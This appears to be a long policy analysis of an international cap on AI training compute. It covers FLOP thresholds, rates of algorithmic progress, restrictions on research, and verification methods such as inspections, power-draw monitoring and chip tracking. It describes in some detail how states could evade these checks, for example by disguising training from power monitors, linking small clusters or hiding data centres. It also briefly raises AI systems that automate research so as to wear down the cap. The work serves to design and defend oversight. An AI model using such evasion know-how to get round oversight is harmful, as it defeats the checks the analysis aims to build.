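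A higher cap is also easier to enforce, because small clusters would take too long to reach it. *A Narrow Path* exempts clusters of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about the speed of 100 H100s, from licensing. A cluster of that size would need more than 300 years to reach the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest exempt cluster would reach the cap in about 32 years under Aguirre's limits, and in only two under the draft by Scher and colleagues, even though that draft's exempt clusters are much smaller. Inspectors enforcing one of the higher caps could ignore the small clusters that are hardest to find, but those caps allow training runs a thousand times larger than the draft does.

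Even the unit needs a careful definition. Miotti's 2023 treaty defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training with shorter numbers, which chips process faster, so under a literal reading, most training operations would not count. Scher and colleagues count the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the total in the format the developer used, whichever is higher.

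### Why monitoring starts at 10²²

At roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, and with 604,800 seconds in a week, sixteen H100s perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 604,800 ≈ 9.7 × 10²¹ FLOP,

which is nearly 10²². The monitored level therefore begins about where a small cluster becomes a serious project. Hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident, and Scher and colleagues report that models trained at this scale have so far appeared harmless.

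Above that level, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation before training starts. Inspectors may ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause if they see worrying behaviour. The developer may use only methods on an approved list.

The monitored band also provides early warning. If models trained with 10²³ FLOP become noticeably more capable from one year to the next, somebody has found better methods, and the cap is probably too high. Without this band, members would know little about how capable a model trained with a permitted amount of computation could be until somebody had built one.

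### How better methods wear the cap down

Suppose algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for any given capability to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use. After five years, the same capability would take 1/243 (1/3⁵) as much compute. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP could then achieve what would have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, around half the compute used to train Grok 4. To hold capability constant, the members would have to lower the cap to 10²⁴ ÷ 243, or about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is below the level at which monitoring now begins, and sixteen H100s could finish such a run in three days.

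The highest estimate Barnett cites is sixtyfold a year. At that rate, after one year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of 6 × 10²⁵. The cap would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, which the same sixteen chips could perform in twelve days.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Cap after one year | Cap after five years | Time until 16 H100s can match a 10²⁴ run of today in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
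| 2-fold | 5 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²² | 4.6 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²¹ | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | 10²³ | 10¹⁹ | 17 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 9 months |

The last column gives a rough idea of how long a falling cap could work, because clusters of up to sixteen H100s may stay outside monitored facilities. That estimate is probably optimistic, since inspectors could fail to find much larger illegal clusters. The five-year figure for sixtyfold progress, 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, is absurd. One H100 can do that much computation in about a second, so progress could only be that fast for a short time.

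The rate of progress also determines how often members need to revise the cap. Miotti's treaty has them meet once a year, which is often enough if progress is threefold a year but far too infrequent if it is sixtyfold. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes an emergency power to change the threshold immediately, which would work better, since even at the highest rate the compute needed falls by only about 30% in a month.

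### Threefold or sixtyfold

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who analysed language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pretraining. Several other estimates are close to that figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, collects three estimates of about threefold or fourfold, including one from Amodei.

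The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each capability level, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the slopes gives sixtyfold a year, and the median slope gives sixteenfold. The post's forecast for the following year was lower, at about twentyfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

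Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and explains why nobody can be much more precise. Developers often keep their training compute secret, particularly for post-training. Researchers may end up fitting a line through a handful of models, which has occasionally given results as implausible as 30,000-fold a year. Developers also tune their models to well-known tests, which exaggerates progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead directly estimated how much capability rises each year at a fixed training budget, and its estimates also varied widely, from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale.

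The estimates also measure somewhat different things. MIRI's figure describes how fast newer models catch up with a capability that an older model already had. Copying the older model can make this much easier. For example, Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. A state with access to a known dangerous model could reproduce it in the same way, but a state trying to go beyond every existing model would have nothing to imitate and would probably progress more slowly. This is a reason to set a cap before a dangerous model exists.

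Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) challenge the yearly arithmetic more fundamentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and measured how much compute each innovation saved. The improvements that work equally well at every scale together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The largest gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its advantage over the older design grew with the size of the training run. From their results, Epoch AI estimates that the transformer reduced the compute needed about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

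If that pattern holds at larger scales, some of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of discoveries came from developers training bigger models, which increased the benefit of one old discovery. A cap would end that part of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues add that large experiments may be needed even to notice an innovation of this kind, and conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

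The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusions about modern models depend on extrapolating to runs tens of thousands of times larger. The experiments also leave out better data and post-training, which may matter more today. Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

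Progress under a cap would probably be slower than the historical rates, but nobody knows by how much. Underestimating it is riskier than overestimating it. If drafters plan for tenfold progress a year and get threefold, they will have banned some harmless models. But if progress is tenfold when they planned for threefold, then after two years a training run at the cap will achieve as much as they expected from about eleven times the compute.

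### Other ways around a compute limit

A violator could get around the threshold without better algorithms by linking many small clusters, each legal on its own. A hundred clusters of sixteen H100s would cost about $50 million and could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a week if they worked together perfectly. In practice they would lose time passing data between sites, but Barnett notes that AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing methods that reduce this loss.

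The draft by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this by treating chips in different places as a single cluster if they work together on a task, and by limiting a cluster's total memory as well as its speed. Barnett suggests that members could also lower the size above which clusters must be monitored, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. However, finding smaller clusters would require more intrusive searches, and skilled cheats might disguise their traffic.

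Longer inference is harder to address because a cap on training does not limit it. Reasoning models get better results by working on a problem for longer, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to such models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of inference may need a large cluster, which inspectors would be watching anyway. But inspectors would then have to distinguish dangerous inference from ordinary use, which is harder than distinguishing training from inference.

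The worst case is a model that can do AI research. Without breaking the cap, it could work inside a permitted facility to find more efficient training methods, which would make the cap less effective. Existing models were allowed to keep running on the assumption that they could not do this, and Amodei's account of AI helping to build its successors casts doubt on that assumption.

New methods can also arrive suddenly. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Members can prepare for steady progress by lowering the cap on a schedule, but after a jump like that, the cap is too high before members realize it. An approach other than deep learning might need far less compute still. Scher and colleagues observe that people learn from much less data than current models, which suggests that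 much more efficient methods exist.

Finally, a cap on new training does not restrict the models that already exceed it. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, meant to keep people from improving those models. This limit looks like the weakest in the draft, because the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s could reach it in about 73 days.

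### What governments could not undo

Barnett's paper is about how governments could lose all ability to restrain AI. It rates fifteen developments by whether governments could reverse them.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and longer inference; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of a model that can operate without people |
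| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; distributed training; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; the influence of AI companies; states' refusal of verification; weak deterrence |

A model counts as "catastrophically dangerous" even if it could do no great harm itself, provided that it could substantially help to build one that would, or that somebody could modify it to cause such harm.

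Everything in the first row is knowledge or software, which people can copy at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects that a determined government can collect, and a government that refuses inspectors one year can admit them the next. The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and one or two are debatable. Methods for distributed training, for example, are as easy to copy as any others, but presumably get the milder rating because states could respond by limiting small clusters more tightly.

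Barnett adds that there may be no warning before a point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or can reliably measure whether a model can automate research. The paper therefore recommends that governments act early, with fairly cheap steps such as tracking chips and keeping chip production concentrated in a few places. These steps would help with hardware but do little about algorithmic progress (the first row of the table). To slow that, governments would have to restrict research.

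### The case for restricting research

Scher and colleagues argue that a cap without research restrictions would need ever more surveillance. As methods improve, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to train a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible. On this view, restricting a few thousand AI researchers may spare a state from having to monitor everyone who owns a computer.

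The draft agreement divides restricted research into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited research, which must stop. A division of the technical body decides what belongs in each class and can move the boundary as the field changes. Members must not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, and each must set penalties strong enough to deter it.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminalisation would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most companies and scientists obey the law, investors would leave, and the work would acquire a stigma. Scher calls the figure speculative, but a cut of that size would let the cap fall much more slowly. If progress, measured in orders of magnitude, is proportional to effort, a tenth of the effort would reduce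 threefold progress a year to 1.12-fold. Over five years, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to only about 6 × 10²³, instead of to 4 × 10²¹. Sixtyfold progress a year would shrink to about 1.5-fold.

Progress may not be proportional to effort. If a hundred teams are pursuing the same ideas, ten might find most of them. The calculation fails completely if AI systems can replace the researchers who left, because one hidden cluster could then do the work of a large laboratory.

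### Objections and replies

Many scientists would object to the principle. Free inquiry is valuable in itself, and governments have often been bad at guessing which research is dangerous. Scher and colleagues accept most of this but see no alternative, and they point out that states already do similar things. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, even when a private citizen worked it out alone. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily gave up certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

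These precedents are weaker than they look. Nuclear weapons design was a narrow subject that governments largely controlled from the start, whereas AI research is spread across companies and universities worldwide. The legal basis for secrecy is also uncertain. In 1979 the American government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violates freedom of speech. The Asilomar biologists chose to restrict their own work, which most AI researchers have not done.

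The prohibited field would also be hard to define. The draft exempts specific applications such as drug discovery, but a more efficient way to train a chemistry model may work just as well for a chatbot. Scher acknowledges that what research will lead to is inherently hard to predict, and that badly designed rules could damage harmless work. One proposed remedy is for researchers in sensitive areas to register their plans in advance. This would protect them from breaking the rules by accident, but also give officials a veto over a large part of computer science.

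A more practical objection is that small groups could continue research unnoticed. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that developers had produced about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s, an amount Scher describes as effectively undetectable. This also weakens the case that a compute cap alone would slow research. However, practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would still need a big cluster to find out which of its ideas worked at scale.

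A team that has secretly found a better method will want to use it on large clusters, which are monitored. By checking the training code there for unfamiliar methods, inspectors could prevent anyone from benefiting much from secret research, even if they never found the researchers. The check would fail against a state with a large hidden data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. To detect one, the paper relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The number of relevant people is at least manageable, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development.

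Political abuse is the objection that should worry supporters most. Scher's catalogue of 28 possible measures includes software that monitors researchers' devices, lie detectors, sting operations and review of papers before publication. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers to repress people or suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development is more dangerous, because superintelligence could give whoever controls it permanent power over everyone else. That reply will convince only people who already think superintelligence is fairly close. Others would do better to insist on the milder measures, such as whistleblower protection, which carries little risk of abuse and which Scher ranks among the most effective ways to find secret projects.

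How much a government needs to restrict research depends on how long the limit has to last. Barnett thinks that some restrictions on research would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. That is right if methods improve sixtyfold a year, but it seems too pessimistic if they improve threefold, because a falling cap could then work for nearly three years. A government that wants an extra year or two for safety research, as Amodei does, might therefore only need to lower the threshold regularly, without restricting research. A cap alone would not sustain the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind, even at the slowest plausible rate of progress.

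## Checking that member states comply

Neither the United States nor China would take the other's word that it had stopped its largest training runs. Scher and colleagues expect each to assume that the other is hiding chips. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, starts from the principle that members must monitor any group of chips large enough to break the agreement. That creates three problems: keeping monitored sites within the rules, following new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. Existing proposals give the most detail on sites that inspectors already know about, but if members can't find hidden chips, they can monitor only what the others choose to disclose.

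### Keeping monitored sites within the rules

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each member registers every cluster above 16 H100s, including its location and its chips' serial numbers, and updates the register every 90 days. The operator of each site declares what the chips are doing. Inspectors then have to confirm that the declared work is permitted and that the chips are doing nothing else.

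Inspectors would begin by counting chips, checking serial numbers, and installing cameras and seals to detect any removal of chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already runs more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate on-site inspections as established and highly effective, though costly and invasive. Inspectors can still be fooled. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, alleging that the scheme included deceiving inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works and check the identity of the staff who show them round.

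A server's electricity use gives inspectors some indication of what it is computing, which they cannot tell by looking at it. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference produces a much less regular pattern. Inspectors could look for the rhythm with a meter on the supply cable, without trusting the operator's hardware or software.

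Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to test whether power readings can reveal AI training. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight disguises they then tried, only one worked, hiding training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. In small experiments, the disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267%. These results are promising, but nobody has yet repeated them at a real data centre. The method also works by detecting a rhythm in power use, so other programs with a similar rhythm would set it off.

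Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip for 23.4 hours. In an earlier experiment, Gargiulo and Kulp had trained a program on labelled examples of AI training and other work. It was right 97% of the time, but when training was disguised in one way it had not seen before, it detected only 48 to 88% of it until they added a second test. Kimpson instead trained a program only on the declared work and had it flag everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

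That false-alarm rate is fine for one chip, but a site with 10,000 chips, each with its own monitor, would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals. The method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If inspectors leave out one kind of permitted work, the monitor raises the alarm almost constantly when that work runs, and they can correct the mistake. But the monitor can miss hidden training, without any sign of a fault, if the operator corrupts the recording. Inspectors can test the monitor by running known training, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every such failure.

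Another approach limits the connections between chips, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry text to and from users but not the updates that chips exchange during training, so a state could not efficiently combine groups for one large training run. The method would need only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The groups would have to be small, because 128 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months.

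Inspectors could also record fingerprints of a data centre's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that computes a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving the centre. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if the data changed but does not reveal the data. If asked later, the operator would have to show that the declared work produces traffic with the same fingerprints. The device is so far only a schematic design.

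### Rerunning the work and counting it on the chip

Inspectors can check a declared training run directly by repeating part of it. The operator provides the code, the data and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Inspectors choose one interval at random, repeat the training from the saved copy at its start and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. AI chips do not always give exactly the same result for the same calculation, so small differences are normal and inspectors need a rule for how much difference to accept.

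The repeated section also shows how much computation the declared work requires. Inspectors can add up all the declared work at a site and compare the total with what the chips could have done in that time. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a month. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only about 280,000 chip-hours, so inspectors must account for more than 96% of the site's capacity to rule one out. At a site with 100,000 chips, they must account for more than 99.6%. If the cap were 10²⁷ FLOP, a forbidden run would occupy the entire larger site for nearly four months, and fairly crude accounting would reveal it.

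Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower threshold does not in itself make monitored sites harder to control, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. That is true of methods that give a clear result for each chip, but less so of this kind of accounting, where a lower threshold leaves much less room for error.

The repetition also exposes the operator's model, so it would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

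The chips could also do the counting themselves. The H100 already has counters for its operations and data traffic, but they are meant for finding faults, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. A stronger design puts a second processor beside the AI chip, in a tamper-proof enclosure, to monitor everything that enters or leaves. Estimates are that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the second processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

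| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Declared chips are present and stay where they are | Available now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any violation that people know about | Available now, but effectiveness is uncertain |
| Slow outside connections | Separate groups of chips cannot train together efficiently | Small changes to existing technology |
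| Power measurement | Whether chips are training a model | Rough estimates of activity now; detection of training tested on single chips and in simulation |
| Traffic fingerprints | Declared work accounts for all traffic | Design only |
| Rerunning declared work | The work took place and needed the stated compute | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip performed | Years of development and replacement |

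In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues think states could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of verification, so that a state would have to evade all six to cheat. They think states could probably evade the technical kinds until research advances considerably. Their analysis covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas the draft starts monitoring at 16 chips.

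If inspectors cannot tell what a site is doing, the draft requires its owner to switch the chips off, and inspectors then confirm that they stay off. Because of this fallback, Koopmanschap and Barten think known sites can be controlled even with today's methods. But a government that joined because it could keep running existing models would lose that benefit at any site inspectors could not verify.

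Most of these methods also detect only training, so the problem of telling dangerous inference from ordinary use remains.

### Following new chips from the factory

Tracking new chips is easier because few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan produces around 90% of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory required. Scher and colleagues estimate that two or three factories can run the TSMC process used to make most AI chips.

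Inspectors could cover most of the world's AI chip production from a small number of sites. They could also compare one stage with the next to check, for example, whether a large shipment of high-bandwidth memory ended up in finished AI chips. A secret factory is currently implausible because chipmaking is so complex and depends on machines from a single supplier.

Under the draft, monitoring covers a chip from manufacture through testing, packaging and assembly to installation at a declared site. Members give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the agreement's technical body approves each move. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors confirm its destruction. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.

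Taiwan's status is a difficulty because China would object to treating it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement with the IAEA and the United States under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China also has a growing chip industry, so full coverage would require inspecting Chinese factories, which China would have to allow if it joined.

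Tracking a chip after its sale is harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. The smuggling shows strong demand, but it is not a fair test of the proposed system. Under current American rules, Nvidia and the server makers are generally not responsible for chips that a distributor resells, unless they knew of a plan to divert them. The agency that enforces the rules also has a small budget and outdated technology.

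Newer methods could help verify where chips are. A chip can use a secret key to prove its identity when it answers a message from a server at a known location, and the time it takes to reply limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds should be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method does not work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and a capable adversary could distort the measurements. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some form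 of location check on exported AI chips.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose a much simpler test. Officials would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or similar office. An owner who has moved thousands of chips abroad would be unlikely to meet many such requests. The test could work before the more advanced technology is ready, but it first needs a register of who owns which chips.

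Tracking still works fairly well as the threshold falls, because inspectors follow every AI chip, however few a dangerous training run would need. Its main weakness is that chip production may not stay as concentrated as it is now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that developing on-chip controls and bringing them into wide use could take about as long as the concentration lasts. Koopmanschap and Barten think production is unlikely to spread out in the next few years. Even if they are right, a government takes an unnecessary risk if it waits for chips with these controls before it starts counting existing ones.

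### Finding chips that nobody declared

Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings that house only about 3 million (15%). This is partly because it looked only for large sites with good public evidence. Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, it attributes 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

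Those chips are probably spread over many places and mostly in ordinary use. The important number for an agreement is how many of them a state could gather in one cluster unnoticed. The next table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes could complete a forbidden run, using the H100 speed assumed in the draft.

| H100s | Power | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP | Detection from outside |
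|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 4 months | Very hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 3 years | Satellites usually find it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 32 years | Hard to tell from other buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 320 years | No distinctive sign |

Satellites mainly find data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs a large water-cooled plant, which looks out of place on such a small building. At a tenth of that size, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. Smaller sites are also more numerous. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary American businesses use about as much electricity as a cluster of 100 chips.

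The 10-megawatt figure comes from one analysis of satellite images by Joshua Clymer, whose program found every site above that size and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Four sites are limited evidence, and intelligence agencies may have much better methods. But the figure applies only if nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that deliberate concealment could make detection uncertain even for sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

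A cluster small enough to avoid detection by satellite would need more than three years to exceed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but little more than a day to exceed the draft's cap of 10²⁴. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then two years from now about 1,100 chips could do what 10,000 can do today.

As the threshold falls, the search for hidden chips fails before the monitoring of declared sites and factories does. Inspectors at those places know which chips to watch, but people searching for undeclared chips have to pick out a small building among thousands of similar ones. A lower threshold makes that building smaller, so more buildings resemble it and fewer people work there who might report it.

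Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searches for data centres. If tracking works, no new chips can reach a hidden site, so members would need to search mainly at the start of the agreement. But chips hidden before the agreement starts could remain useful for a long time. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced only about 0.45% of them a year, though failures would presumably become more common as chips age.

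Domestic authorities can do much of the initial search by requiring owners to report their clusters, examining sales records and interviewing the technicians who build data centres. Scher and colleagues expect clusters above 10,000 H100s to be monitored from the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. They allow two years for the rest, although the agreement itself gives members only 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 H100s under monitoring.

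Domestic police are no help if the government itself is hiding the chips. In Iraq, IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. The agency has since used a much wider range of information about each country as a whole. An AI agreement would similarly depend on information from intelligence agencies and from people inside secret projects. The draft forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and offers them and their families asylum. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively easy to start but say their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

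The draft also allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, in which inspectors get access to a suspected site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Doing so would look suspicious but would be within the rules. This seems a serious weakness, because challenge inspections are meant to catch secret projects. A better rule would let an inspection go ahead unless most members objected, which would require a larger council.

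### Secrets and surveillance

A company's training code and data are among its most valuable secrets, and some data centres also do military work. Inspectors who review the code and data for a monitored run must not remove storage devices, and the technical body must log their access to data. Sensitive sites may get more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. But the technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China. A company in a third country might reasonably fear that this would benefit its two strongest foreign competitors.

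Better technology could make compliance checks less intrusive. Traffic fingerprints and tamper-proof processors are meant to show that an operator follows the rules without revealing its work, but most of the methods that protect secrets best are not ready. Scher and Thiergart point out that greater physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so an agreement signed soon would probably be much more intrusive than one signed in several years. That intrusiveness will give some governments a reason not to join.

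Critics also fear that verification would strengthen surveillance states. To enforce the agreement, a government would need to know who owns AI chips, what they are running and where certain researchers work. It could use the same knowledge against journalists or political opponents. The draft also allows for remote switches that the Executive Council could use to disable chips. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralise information and power. They suggest limiting verification to very large projects and requiring several parties to approve any use of the technology for enforcement.

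Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company could build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear facilities. In their view, narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries would reduce the risk of abuse.

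Even if the comparison holds, it is unclear who would enforce those safeguards. Each member sets up its own domestic system, and nothing in the draft lets an outside court or a citizen challenge how a government uses it. Control by several countries protects the members from each other, but it does much less to protect researchers from surveillance by their own government. The whistleblower protections have the same gap, because asylum helps only those who manage to leave the country.

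The extent of the surveillance depends heavily on the threshold. Monitoring a few hundred very large data centres need not affect ordinary people much. Requiring governments to find every cluster of 16 chips would extend monitoring to universities and small companies, and further still if better methods forced that number down. A low threshold therefore needs much stronger safeguards than the draft contains.

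## Why a state stays outside and what could bring it in

A state that hasn't signed an agreement doesn't have to admit inspectors, so governments that want a limit to hold must make membership more attractive than staying outside. What would persuade a reluctant state depends on its reasons for staying out. A very simple model shows why even a state that fears AI might refuse to join.

### A game between two states

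The numbers in this example are invented. Two states each choose between restraining their AI development and racing. If both show restraint, each gets 5. If only one races, it wins and gets 10, while the other gets −10. If both race, each gets 0. But if either state races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, in which case each gets −100 instead.

A state that races while the other holds back can then expect 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. The state that holds back can expect −10 − 90p. If both race, each can expect −100p.

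| Chance of catastrophe | Own choice | If the other shows restraint | If the other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Restraint | 5 | −10.9 |
| 1% | Race | 8.9 | −1 |
| 10% | Restraint | 5 | −19 |
| 10% | Race | −1 | −10 |

At a 1% chance, each state does best to race whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get −1 each, although each would have got 5 if neither had raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A treaty does not solve it by itself, because each member gains 3.9 by breaking the treaty while the other keeps it.

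Racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint when 10 − 110p falls below 5, which happens once p, the chance of catastrophe, exceeds about 4.5%. Each state then does best to hold back if the other does, so a deal could last if each were sure of the other. But a state whose rival races still does better by racing too, at any chance of catastrophe below 100%. Two frightened governments that expect each other to race will therefore both race.

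The more likely a state thinks catastrophe is, the less sure it needs to be that the other state will show restraint. At a 5% chance of catastrophe, it should show restraint only if it is at least 95% confident that the other will too. At 10% it needs 60% confidence, and at 20% about a third. A government that thinks the danger is high could therefore accept fairly imperfect inspections.

In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a fuller model puts one state ahead of the other. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs C. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause as well when

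C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × R − 1.

R is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. A similar formula applies when the rival races. With σ at 0.1, the formulas give these thresholds for C, in multiples of the value of a safe win:

| Situation | Leader pauses if rival pauses | Laggard pauses if rival pauses | Leader pauses if rival races | Laggard pauses if rival races |
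|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even contest, winner takes all | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Leader has an 88% chance, winner takes all | always | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |
| Even contest, safe loser keeps 30% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

If the contest is even and a catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. If one side is clearly ahead and a catastrophe would be just as bad, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion". Making losing less terrible can also encourage restraint, as the last row shows.

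The model may make a moratorium look more attractive than it would be in reality. Its formulas treat pausing as developing with maximum safety, so a state that pauses can still win. Under a cap that stopped everyone's large training runs, it could not. The results therefore fit an agreement to slow down better than one to halt. They also depend heavily on the 15% figure. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

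### Fear of losing a lead

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects statements by American senators of both parties that their country must beat China in AI, along with Xi Jinping's 2018 order that China occupy the high ground in the core technologies. A government that talks this way sees restraint mainly as giving its rival an advantage.

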